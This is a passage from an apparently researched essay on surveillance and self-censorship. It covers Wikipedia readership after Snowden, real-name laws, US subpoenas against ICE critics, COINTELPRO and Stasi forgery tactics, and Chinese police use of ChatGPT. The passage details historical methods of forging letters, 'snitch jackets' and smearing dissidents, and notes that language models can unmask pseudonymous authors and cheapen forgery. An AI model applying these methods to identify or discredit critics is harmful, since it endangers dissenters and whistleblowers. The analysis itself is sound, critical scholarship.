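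Penney left out the "Hamas" article because two wars in Gaza had raised its readership more than tenfold. The last row matters most for the size of the effect. If all of Wikipedia lost 15 percent of its views that month, the Snowden revelations might explain a drop of about 10 percentage points, much less than the 30 percent reported in headlines.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, relied on Penney's analysis when it sued the NSA, and the Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to criticise it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argues that the decline in 35 of the 48 articles could not have begun with Snowden's disclosures, because their busiest month came before May 2013. That test is too strict, because monthly readership fluctuates with the news, and an article could peak in 2012 and still lose readers to fear in 2013.

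Salzberg's objection about timing is better. Total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, when people looked up "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate". When he set the break in the model to May, before the leaks, the model still showed one. Readers losing interest in terrorism after the bombing could produce much the same pattern as readers becoming afraid. The comparison articles can't rule this out, because the bombing hadn't drawn readers to "Bridge" or "Port authority". In his *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), he made clear that he was criticizing Penney's model and data, not this kind of study in general.

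The two also disagree about how long the effect lasted. Penney thought it might be permanent. Salzberg added figures for 2015 to 2018 and found that average views had often returned to about their level before June 2013. Neither set of figures settles this. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that Penney counted only views from desktop computers, which phones were gradually replacing, so the count would have fallen slowly even without any fear. The source that Salzberg links for the later years counts all devices, so switching to it would produce an apparent recovery.

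The leaks probably did put some people off looking up sensitive subjects, reducing such reading by perhaps 5 to 10 percent in the first months, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Reading may also be easier to deter than speaking, because someone loses almost nothing by not looking up "Dirty bomb", while a person with a grievance against an employer or a government may want very much to speak.

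### Reminding people that someone is watching

Experiments avoid the problem of coincidental news because researchers decide at random who feels watched. Elizabeth Stoycheff ran the best-known one, published in 2016, with 255 people. Some first read a notice reminding them that the government might monitor their online activity. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. They said how willing they would be to comment on, share or like the post, and what they thought most other Americans believed about the strikes.

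The reminder of surveillance mainly affected people who thought surveillance was justified. They became less willing to express their opinion when they believed it was in the minority. People who thought surveillance unjustified were not deterred in the same way. This pattern is odd if fear of punishment is the cause, since the people who trusted the government had the least to fear from it. The study measured what people said they would do about a single post, and its sample was small.

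In 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published experiments comparing human and automated monitoring, with nearly 1,200 participants in total. In one, people came up with ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI system supposedly monitored them. Those who thought an AI was monitoring them produced fewer ideas and complained more about the monitoring. The experiments concerned work, not politics, but they suggest that automated monitoring can provoke resistance as well as caution.

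Penney later proposed a theory that fits Stoycheff's result better than fear of prosecution does. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he argues that people who feel watched and aren't sure how to behave copy what others do. On this view, surveillance pushes people towards the opinions they think are normal, even when nobody has threatened them. If he is right, researchers who count posts will miss part of the effect, because people may go on posting but say safer things.

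A 2014 Pew Research Center survey supports the idea that fear of other people's reactions silences people at least as much as fear of the state. Eighty-six percent of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA's surveillance in person, but only 42 percent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it there. People were more willing to post if they thought their followers agreed with them. The government could have monitored their posts whether or not their followers agreed, so fear of surveillance probably doesn't explain that difference.

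### When a country demands real names

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to check users' identities against their national registration numbers before letting them post. The government wanted to reduce abuse after several widely reported cases of online harassment. People could still post under a nickname, but the site's operator now knew who they were. In 2009 the government extended the rule to every site with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

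The law reduced abuse less than its supporters had hoped. The Korean communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger change in online political discussions, where swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30 percent. Most of that drop came from people who had posted only once or twice, and the heaviest users hardly changed. Participation seems to have dipped at first and then largely recovered.

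The law's effect on political speech is much less clear, because researchers mostly counted insults. The law could make possible prosecutions like that of a blogger known as "Minerva", whose gloomy economic forecasts had a large following. The authorities arrested him in January 2009 after tracing him through the records of the site where he posted, and a court acquitted him three months later. YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site in 2009 to avoid checking names, and some Koreans moved to foreign services that the law didn't cover.

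In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from a South Korean internet company. The next year the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's online real-name law. The judges found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts, and thought it did too much harm to free expression and put personal data at too much risk. A separate rule requiring real names on news sites during election campaigns survived until 2021.

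China introduced real-name rules for microblogs in 2012. King-wa Fu, Chung-hong Chan and Michael Chau studied posts on Weibo, the largest Chinese microblog, before and after the change, and concluded that the policy might have stopped some users from writing about social and political subjects. A firmer conclusion is difficult because censors were deleting posts throughout, and a post that a frightened user never wrote looks the same in the data as one that a censor removed quickly.

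Weibo gave researchers a cleaner test on 28 April 2022, when it began to show every user's province, or their country if they were abroad. Leo Yang Yang and Yiqing Xu had been collecting comments under the posts of 165 government and media accounts in real time, before censors could delete them. The labels were officially meant to stop people abroad from spreading harmful information, but overseas users commented as much as before. Users in China commented much less on local issues in other provinces, and critical comments fell the most. The labels had led to more replies that insulted people for where they came from.

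The Chinese state already had those users' names, so it learned nothing new from the labels. The labels gave other users a small piece of identifying information, and those users did the silencing. An engineer like Kestrel might likewise worry about colleagues, future employers and strangers as much as about the company's lawyers. Showing someone's province is also much less revealing than unmasking them.

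The American news site HuffPost changed its commenting rules twice within about a year. It first let people comment under names they could easily replace, then required a lasting pseudonym tied to a verified account, and finally moved comments to Facebook, where people mostly use real names. Alfred Moore, Rolf Fredheim and colleagues found that comments became more thoughtful when lasting pseudonyms arrived, and less thoughtful after the move to Facebook. That move also changed who took part and how people found the discussion, so names may not be the whole explanation. Still, a site that can permanently ban a pseudonym gets much of what real names are supposed to achieve without learning who anyone is.

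### The American subpoenas

The US government is trying to identify people who criticise ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, online. The effort began with administrative subpoenas, which a federal agency can issue without a judge's approval and a company can refuse unless a court enforces them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has long used them for ordinary investigations.

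Nobody outside the government knows how many of the subpoenas concern critics. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that a subpoena usually becomes public only when a company tells the user and the user goes to court. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that DHS had sent hundreds of subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord in recent months. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), they sought the details of anonymous accounts that had criticised ICE or pointed to where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of them.

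After reading about an Afghan asylum seeker, a man in the Philadelphia area emailed the government urging it to apply "principles of common sense and decency". DHS subpoenaed Google for his details. About two weeks after he learned of the subpoena, two agents and a local police officer came to his home to question him (Military.com, *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism*, 2026). He challenged the subpoena in court, and DHS withdrew it within days. His lawyers said it was the fifth such case they knew of. Because DHS kept withdrawing subpoenas that users challenged, judges had little chance to rule on them.

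Prosecutors then turned to grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether to bring federal criminal charges. Grand jury subpoenas are subject to secrecy rules and harder to fight. Prosecutors usually issue them without a request from the jurors or a judge's approval. In April, The Intercept (2026) reported that a subpoena had ordered Reddit to appear before a grand jury in Washington. *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. DHS withdrew its administrative subpoena when the user challenged it, and the government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information. That case is under seal and on appeal in Washington.

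Bloomberg's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports that one prosecutor signed subpoenas to both Reddit and X, requiring them to deliver the requested records to an ICE office. The subpoenas did not specify which laws the users' comments had broken, according to Engadget's *The DOJ is reportedly asking Reddit and X for the identities*.

In November 2026 four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X sued to stop what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". Their lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made the case public on 27 November. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) says the filings identify 35 subpoenas and suggest there are many more. The plaintiffs allege that the government started the investigation in bad faith, to gather intelligence on dissenters and retaliate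 against them. They want to represent everyone whose details the investigation has sought or will seek.

The government denies this. An ICE spokesperson told Newsweek that any allegation that the agency is trying to "squash" free speech is false and that it investigates credible threats to its staff and their families (Robinson, 2026, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*). DHS said of an earlier Reddit subpoena that it was investigating threats against officers and doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to expose them, in a statement printed by Military.com (*Lawsuit*, 2026).

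Either account could be true of some of the subpoenas. One plaintiff responded to an ICE-related shooting by writing "Burn ICE to the ground". A prosecutor could describe that as a threat, though most readers would take it as furious rhetoric. Another, a college student, aimed an expletive at DHS, ICE and President Trump, which is hard to describe as a threat. The ACLU chose these four plaintiffs to represent the rest, so they are probably not its weakest examples, and the other posts could look better or worse for the government.

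No court has yet ruled on whether Investigation 18 is lawful. Chief Judge James Boasberg ordered the file unsealed. According to the Free Speech Center, the government must reply by 14 December, and Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January 2027 about whether to temporarily halt the investigation.

ACLU lawyers call the subpoenas chilling, but nobody has published a measurement of how they affect what people post, and the people who sue over them are those who were not silenced. Better evidence comes from a trial over a separate government campaign to arrest and deport foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian activism. Professors testified that they had cancelled travel, dropped pieces of writing or stayed away from protests. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, found that the government had deliberately chilled their speech in violation of the First Amendment.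 The testimony is still self-reported, but the government's lawyers could cross-examine the professors about it.

### Has anyone used AI to identify critics?

The American subpoenas don't depend on AI. They ask companies for records, which in Reddit's case can include a user's email address, phone number, payment details and the internet addresses they connected from. Reddit doesn't require a real name or even an email address, but an internet address can lead to a provider that knows who pays the bill. The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user* says Reddit received 1,179 requests from law enforcement worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed data in 82 percent of cases, though most of the requests presumably had nothing to do with politics.

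Governments have used AI to screen people whose names they already had. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites 2025 reports of an "AI-fueled" American programme called "Catch and Revoke", which reviewed the social media accounts of student visa holders. The group had to rely mostly on leaks, procurement notices and public statements for its account of how intelligence agencies use AI, so there may be other uses that are not publicly known.

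Police have also used AI to identify protesters. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition, which the Russian government had not denied, and that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

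No government or employer is publicly known to have unmasked a pseudonymous critic by using a language model to match their writing. The 2026 studies show that this could work, and anyone who did it privately would have little reason to announce it. The nearest documented example for written criticism is an attempt that OpenAI reported in October 2025, when it banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. OpenAI said the model had returned only information that was already public.

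### How people adapt

People who feel watched can move to more private channels instead of falling silent. In 2014 South Korean prosecutors announced that they would monitor online rumours more closely, after President Park Geun-hye complained about insults. Within weeks, well over a million South Koreans joined Telegram, many of them leaving KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, in a move Koreans called "cyber asylum". An encrypted chat with friends protects people fairly well, but it doesn't help them warn strangers about dangers such as faulty insulin pumps.

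Chinese internet users have long used coded language. They have called the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings of 4 June "May 35th", and in 2021 they spread the phrase "lying flat" to express disaffection with overwork. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, surveyed 526 Weibo users and found various strategies for getting round censorship. Coded language works best against keyword filters. A language model trained on enough internet text can probably explain "May 35th" as well as any user, and the code doesn't hide who wrote it. Readers who don't know the code also can't understand the message.

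Some people delete what they have already posted. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) compared about seven million tweets by Hong Kong users with a random sample of other accounts. After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Hong Kong users were over a third more likely than the comparison group to delete or restrict their accounts and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also posted less about subjects that mainland platforms censor. Deletion can hide posts from someone who starts looking later, but not from anyone who already has a copy.

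Others use an account once and abandon it, which makes them hard to match, as the film-forum test suggested. But if Kestrel posted the reports from a new account and never returned, nobody would be there to answer when the company called the reports fake.

Counting posts can miss the effect of a new threat. The total might hardly change while criticism moves to closed groups, becomes vaguer or comes from accounts that nobody has a reason to believe.

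### The chance of being caught, and the price

Suppose the engineer values getting the pump reports out at 10 on some private scale and counts losing the job as a harm of 100. If being identified means dismissal, posting is worthwhile as long as the chance of being identified is below 10 percent. When finding Kestrel required an expensive investigator, the engineer might have guessed that chance was 2 percent. If an AI system raises it to 45 percent, the engineer stays quiet. A law that reduced the harm of being identified from 100 to 20, for example by guaranteeing reinstatement and back pay, would make posting worthwhile again even at 45 percent.

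Here the chance and the penalty are multiplied, so reducing either by the same proportion has the same effect. Real people may not weigh them equally. Criminologists who study deterrence generally find that the certainty of being caught discourages crime more than the severity of the sentence does. If the same is true of dissent, easier identification matters more than this calculation suggests. But planning a leak is different from planning a burglary, and people can act only on the risk they believe they face. Nobody seems to have tested whether the unmasking studies of 2026 changed how anyone posts.

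Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model that separates the two. Each person wants to express a certain level of dissent, from 0 for none to 1 for the most extreme, and has a certain boldness, which measures how much they value speaking their mind compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how severely to punish and how closely to watch. Its chance of noticing a statement rises with how closely it watches, and also with how extreme the statement is:

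Chance of being noticed = v + (1 − v) × a

In this model, surveillance and expressed dissent each range from 0 to 1. In one example, a group has a boldness of 2, and the authority tolerates no dissent and punishes every offender equally, with a severity of 1. With no surveillance, everyone says what they want to. At half surveillance, people who want to express less than a third of the maximum dissent say nothing, while those who want to express more express all the dissent they want to. At complete surveillance, the threshold rises to a half. Closer surveillance silences mild critics first because they gain too little from speaking to accept the risk. If the authority instead raises the severity to 2.5, nobody in the group speaks at any level of surveillance.

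When punishment grows with the offence, people with a boldness of 2 facing a severity of 3 tone down what they say instead of going silent. Their dissent reaches at most a third of the maximum without surveillance, and at most a sixth at half surveillance. Daymude and colleagues think this describes China, where small complaints such as "lying flat" circulate but larger ones mostly don't.

Daymude and colleagues also fit Snowden's leaks and the Hong Kong law into the model, but they chose these examples to illustrate it, so the fit doesn't test the model. The pattern is still suggestive. The leaks changed what people believed about being watched but not the penalties they faced, and the measured effect was modest and disputed. The Hong Kong law brought severe penalties and prompted people to erase records of their own past. The paper also cites a 2017 survey by Penney in which receiving a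 personal legal threat or knowing for certain that one was being watched led to more self-censorship than the mere existence of a law. In South Korea, occasional commenters changed their behaviour, much as the model would predict for people with little at stake.

The model assumes that the authority never punishes the wrong person, but the systems tested so far do name innocent people. Such mistakes can encourage or discourage dissent. An engineer who might be dismissed for somebody else's post gains less by keeping quiet. However, colleagues who fear being mistaken for Kestrel have a reason to want Kestrel to stop.

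The model also assumes that surveillance is free. The authority's only losses come from the dissent it tolerates and the punishments it carries out. Its best policy is therefore to tolerate no dissent, watch everything and threaten a punishment so severe that nobody dares to speak and nobody has to be punished. Few real governments have come close to this, partly because surveillance has always been expensive. AI makes the model's assumption of free surveillance more realistic.

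Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts out moderate and changes its policy by trial and error. In one run it began with little tolerance, found that it would have to punish most of the population, and gradually relaxed until it allowed everything. Later it tightened the limit step by step, and the most outspoken people toned down their dissent a little each time to stay within it. How often and how fast the authority suppressed dissent depended heavily on whether people put up with punishment early on, because that made repression harder to sustain. When users challenged the DHS subpoenas in court, the agency withdrew them, and the government then moved to grand juries, where challenges are harder to bring.

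## What happened when governments could both identify dissenters and forge evidence against them?

A government can learn a critic's name through subpoenas like those sent to Reddit and X. If it is also willing to forge letters and documents, it can use what it knows to turn the critic's friends, employers and relatives against them. The FBI did this to Americans from 1956 to 1971, and the East German secret police did it until the state collapsed in 1989. In 2026 OpenAI published evidence that Chinese police have been doing it to critics abroad. The FBI and the East Germans could identify critics and forge evidence without AI, which now makes both easier, and they wrote down much of what they did.

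### COINTELPRO

In August 1956 the FBI began a secret programme against the American Communist Party called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The FBI later used it against the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black organisations, and the student and antiwar movements that it called the New Left. Most of what the public knows about the programme comes from the US Senate Select Committee chaired by Frank Church, whose staff read more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and questioned the agents responsible. According to the committee's report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), the FBI approved 2,370 separate actions in 15 years, or about three a week.

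The FBI could easily find out who belonged to these groups because it had informers inside them and tapped their telephones. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a companion volume by the committee, describes twelve secret mail-opening programmes that the FBI and the CIA ran between 1940 and 1973, and warrantless break-ins by both agencies. The committee thought this information contributed to what followed, because it showed agents each group's weaknesses.

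Agents exploited the weaknesses with forged letters. More than a quarter of the approved actions aimed to set a group's members against one another or to drive allies apart. In one letter, agents told the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, that the Black Panther Party was planning to kill him, hoping he would retaliate against the Panthers' leaders. In others, they posed as local businessmen and told the Episcopal Church that a civil rights group seeking its money had invited them to join a fraud. Agents also sent an anonymous letter and made three anonymous calls to the bishop of a priest who let the Panthers serve breakfasts in his church, and the priest was soon working elsewhere.

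Before the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, an antiwar coalition handed out forms asking residents to house demonstrators. Agents filled in 217 of them with invented names and addresses. After demonstrators made long journeys to houses that didn't exist, the organisers discarded every form, including the genuine offers, because they had no easy way to tell which were real.

Agents also used the "snitch jacket", making a loyal member of a group look like a police informer through rumours, anonymous calls and faked informers' reports. In one case the FBI learned from a wiretap on the Panthers where a fugitive was hiding. After his arrest, agents wrote to his half-brother, in a deliberately clumsy scrawl, that the woman whose call they had overheard had turned him in to pay her rent. The lie was believable because something really had given the fugitive away, and the half-brother could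 not have known it was a wiretap. Some of the targeted groups had murdered suspected informers. George Moore, who headed the FBI section responsible, testified that as far as he knew nobody had died because of the technique. When the committee's staff asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure."

The best-known forgery was a letter to Martin Luther King. The FBI had hidden microphones in his hotel rooms, and in November 1964 it mailed him a tape of the recordings with an unsigned letter, written as if by a Black American he had let down. The letter called him a fraud, gave him 34 days and said there was only one thing left for him to do. King took this as a demand that he kill himself. By the time his wife opened the package in January, the deadline had passed and he had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize. The recordings were apparently real,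 but the FBI had invented the sender. King and his aides guessed that the FBI was responsible, since hardly anyone else could have made the tape, but they could not prove it.

It is hard to say how much COINTELPRO reduced dissent, because nearly all the evidence comes from FBI field offices' reports to their own headquarters. The offices reported at least four assaults as results of their work. One reported that a draft counsellor in San Diego had been "completely ostracized" after an informer hinted that he had betrayed two men. Another wrote to an activist's husband suggesting that she was unfaithful, and reported four months later that the couple had separated. After a Miami television station broadcast a documentary made with secret FBI material, agents claimed that the number of visitors at Nation of Islam meetings had halved. For many other actions, the US Senate Select Committee found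 no reported results.

The agents thought the programme had worked best against the Klan, where they had good informers, and badly against the New Left, partly because they had never decided who belonged to it. Forgery seems to have depended on knowing the targets.

### The burglary at Media

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight antiwar activists who called themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took its files. They mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress. In one document, an official recommended more interviews with dissenters because these would "enhance the paranoia endemic in these circles". The Washington Post published a story about the files on 24 March.

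On 27 April the FBI closed COINTELPRO "for security reasons", but allowed similar actions in exceptional cases. The burglary had also revealed the programme's name on a routing slip, but nobody outside the FBI knew what it meant. Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, sued for documents that would explain it and won the first of them in December 1973. The Senate inquiry followed. According to Gallup, the share of Americans with a highly favourable opinion of the FBI fell from 84 percent in 1965 to 37 percent in 1975, though Watergate probably explains some of the fall.

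The burglars kept their secret for almost 43 years, until several of them came forward in 2014. The FBI assigned about 200 agents to the case and had a sketch of Bonnie Raines, who had visited the office beforehand posing as a student. It also tried to find the photocopier the group had used. It closed the investigation in 1976 without charging anyone.

I doubt

 that a group like theirs could do the same now. Its members' phones, their cars' number plates and any doorbell cameras nearby would probably identify them before anyone analysed their prose. If not, investigators could compare the statement that the group sent with the files to the published writing of antiwar activists around Philadelphia. The group's leader, William Davidon, taught physics at a nearby college and often spoke against the war, so his name would have been on any such list. One short statement is much less to go on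 than the years of posts in the ETH Zurich tests, but the list would also have been much shorter.

The documents would stand a better chance. People believed them in 1971 even though anybody with a typewriter could have faked an FBI memo and the FBI itself was forging letters every week. They believed them because the FBI had admitted the burglary and Attorney General John Mitchell had asked the Post not to publish, which he probably wouldn't have done if the documents were a hoax. Reporters could also telephone people named in some of the files, including staff at Swarthmore College who had helped the FBI watch a philosophy professor.

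Today an attorney general might call the files AI-generated instead, and in the American experiments on the liar's dividend, such claims worked best against written evidence. The claim would probably delay belief more than prevent it. Reporters could still phone the people in the files, and a court or Senate committee could order the FBI to produce its own copies. A government that controls its courts and newspapers would have much less to fear from such a leak.

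### How the Stasi found anonymous writers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had around 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Together they made up more than one percent of the population. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

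From 1949 to 1974 the BBC's German service broadcast *Letters without Signature*, a programme of anonymous letters from East German listeners. The Stasi intercepted many of the letters and tried to identify the writers by comparing their handwriting with official forms and other samples. It also kept a reference collection of type from different typewriters. Karl-Heinz Borchardt, a schoolboy in Greifswald, wrote to the programme after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Stasi traced him, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. Officers could also take scent samples from leaflets, store them in sealed jars and have dogs compare them with a suspect's scent.

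Identifying someone by their handwriting was slow. In 1981 someone murdered a seven-year-old boy in Halle and left his body in a suitcase with newspapers containing filled-in crosswords. The police and the Stasi collected more than 550,000 handwriting samples and took most of a year to find the woman who had filled them in. The murderer was her daughter's boyfriend, who had used newspapers from her flat. The state could do this for a murdered child, but not for every rude letter about the government. A language model can now compare tens of thousands of authors in an afternoon, though it could just as easily lead the police to the wrong member of a household.

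### Decomposition

In the 1970s the Stasi increasingly turned from arresting its critics to secretly wrecking their lives, a practice it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Its Directive 1/76 of January 1976 set out the methods. Officers were to damage a person's reputation by combining true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They were also to arrange failures at work and create suspicion within groups. The recommended tools included anonymous letters and telephone calls, and compromising photographs of real or staged meetings.

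In 1986 Stasi officers placed newspaper advertisements in the name of Wolfgang Templin, a civil rights campaigner in East Berlin. For weeks strangers wrote to the family or came to the door about things the Templins had never offered or ordered. The callers had done nothing wrong, and Templin could hardly complain to the police about a state agency that would deny everything.

Steinert (2023), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, compared East German counties between 1984 and 1988. Counties with more spies per person under observation had fewer political prisoners and relied more on decomposition. Steinert explains this with precision and recall, which researchers also use to evaluate unmasking systems. A regime that tolerates no opposition cares most about recall, meaning catching every opponent, so when its information is poor it also arrests people who may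 be harmless. With better information, it can leave harmless people alone and harass its real opponents in ways that nobody can trace to the state.

If other governments behave like this, better identification could lead to fewer arrests and more anonymous harassment, and an outside observer counting prisoners would think repression was easing. But Steinert studied one unusually well-informed police state over five years. Other researchers he cites have found that dictatorships that increase digital surveillance also tend to use more violence. He expects governments that want to save money, unlike those that want complete control, to arrest more people as their information improves.

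The Stasi ended with the state it protected. After mass protests brought down the Berlin Wall in November 1989, crowds occupied Stasi offices around the country while officers were still destroying files. Since 1992 people have been able to read their Stasi files. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident, learned from hers that her husband was one of the informers reporting on her.

### Did the spying damage trust?

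The files also record how many informers worked in most counties, which let Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch look for lasting damage. Simply comparing counties with many and few informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have sent informers to places where people already distrusted the government. Steinert makes the same point about his own data.

To get round this, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two such counties might therefore have had similar people, industries and laws but different numbers of informers. The economists also predicted each county's informer numbers from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the predicted part in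 their main estimates. This removes differences that arose from something about the county itself.

Researchers used surveys of East Germans taken after reunification, classifying people by where they had lived before the Wall fell, even if they had since moved. The results compare counties one standard deviation apart in informers per resident, roughly the difference between 38 and 52 informers per 10,000 residents.

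| Outcome after reunification | Effect of about 14 more informers per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers (2003 and 2008) | Down 0.1 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | Down 4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | Down 84 euros |
| Share of time spent unemployed | Up 1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | Down 1.6 percentage points |

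The effect on trust is small for any one person, but people answered the questions about trust more than a decade after the Stasi had gone. The economic effects are larger than one might expect from distrust alone. Lichter and colleagues attribute much of them to lower levels of education among people from heavily watched counties. The Stasi could keep suspected opponents out of university, so some of that education gap may reflect direct punishment rather than distrust.

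The design fails if something else also changed at the district borders. Lichter and colleagues answer that districts had no power to make laws, and that industry and population were similar on both sides. They also found that counties that later had more informers did not differ significantly from the others in voting, unemployment or religion in the 1920s and 1930s. But that check used only 102 county observations and had wide margins of error, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The borders also produce little contrast in informer density. Neighbouring counties differed by an average of 0.149 percentage points across a district border and 0.121 within a district.

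More generally, the economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that many studies linking old institutions to modern outcomes overstate their certainty, because nearby places resemble each other for many reasons. Comparing neighbours reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study passed peer review, and the published version (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) also reports lower trust.

Even if the estimates are right, they cover everything the Stasi did with its informers, including arrests, lost promotions and decomposition. They can't separate the harm caused by surveillance from the harm caused by forged letters and planted rumours. Surveillance probably caused more of the harm, because most East Germans never became targets of decomposition.

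### A police official's ChatGPT account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT account that the company had banned and linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the effort "industrialized" (Lyngaas, *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*). According to the user, 300 operators worked on the operations in one province alone.

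The operators mostly used ChatGPT to edit their paperwork, though much of the press coverage was about AI. Some of the forgeries predate today's image and text generators, and OpenAI had no information on how the operators made others.

| What the user described | Known use of AI | What OpenAI found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian | None | Voice of America reported the rumour in 2023, and an X account posted an obituary that August |
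| Forged US county court papers, meant to get a social media account removed | None | Nothing. The user quoted an official as saying that the attempt was never completed |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | None | Nothing |
| Fake accounts in dissidents' names | None | Five Bluesky accounts resembling the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day |
| False complaints to platforms about dissidents' accounts | Some came with AI-generated "screenshots", according to the user | X had restricted Hui Bo's account, for reasons OpenAI could not confirm |
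| Smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | ChatGPT refused to help plan it. One account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated | Matching hashtags and cartoons on several sites, with very few views |

According to the reports, the operators also ran Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. OpenAI could not confirm this. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* suggests the team probably used a different model to prepare the Takaichi campaign after ChatGPT refused, in which case the refusal did little to hinder the team.

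Many of the other tactics resembled those the FBI used in 1968. Officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters as if neighbours had put them up. The user also described the arrest of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but OpenAI does not explain how officers identified her.

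The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but can't verify them, and the user was writing for superiors who presumably wanted to hear about successes. The public posts drew little engagement, with fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 that one unit made on Western platforms receiving over 300 shares or comments. Hui Bo and the dissident Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", still had active accounts at the end of November 2025.

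Banning the account doesn't seem to have stopped this kind of activity. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts that the company thought had probably originated in China. The first appeared to belong to a private technology company working for provincial governments. Its users asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks on him. The second group produced batches of comments, some of them harassing dissidents, for X accounts posing as independent users. It also asked ChatGPT to design a system to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send out alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

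That second group provides the clearest known case of people asking one AI model for help with both watching critics and faking opposition to them. OpenAI suspected links to China's police but could not establish who the group worked for. Most of the group's posts attracted little or no attention.

### Small audiences and old-fashioned labour

In all three countries, officials based their forgeries on what they had learned through surveillance. The FBI knew whose call had given the fugitive away, and the Stasi had facts to mix with its falsehoods. Because a dossier on someone's friends, debts and quarrels contains most of what a forger needs, better AI tools for unmasking people would also make fabrications more convincing.

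The forgers also rarely needed to convince the public. They wrote to one husband, one bishop or one half-brother, and the Chinese operators sent forged court papers to a platform's moderators. These readers had no way to test the documents forensically and often had a reason to act quickly. A company that had identified the engineer behind Kestrel could do serious harm with one forged message to the engineer's closest colleague, without any journalist or fact-checker seeing it. The poor performance of the Chinese posts on public platforms is therefore only weak evidence that AI forgeries are harmless.

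Labour used to limit how often governments forged evidence against dissenters. For letters that might do serious harm, FBI supervisors weighed the likely damage against the benefit, and then someone had to write convincingly as a Klansman's churchgoing neighbour or a radical student. The East Germans needed a huge staff. A language model can do the writing and much of the research for a few dollars. If supervisors still have to approve such letters, they will read each proposal less carefully when they get 3,000 a week than when they get three. Models don't yet replace the people who put up posters or pose as immigration officials. As forged letters become common, readers may also grow more suspicious, which would weaken both the forgeries and genuine warnings about informers.

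### The cases nobody knows about

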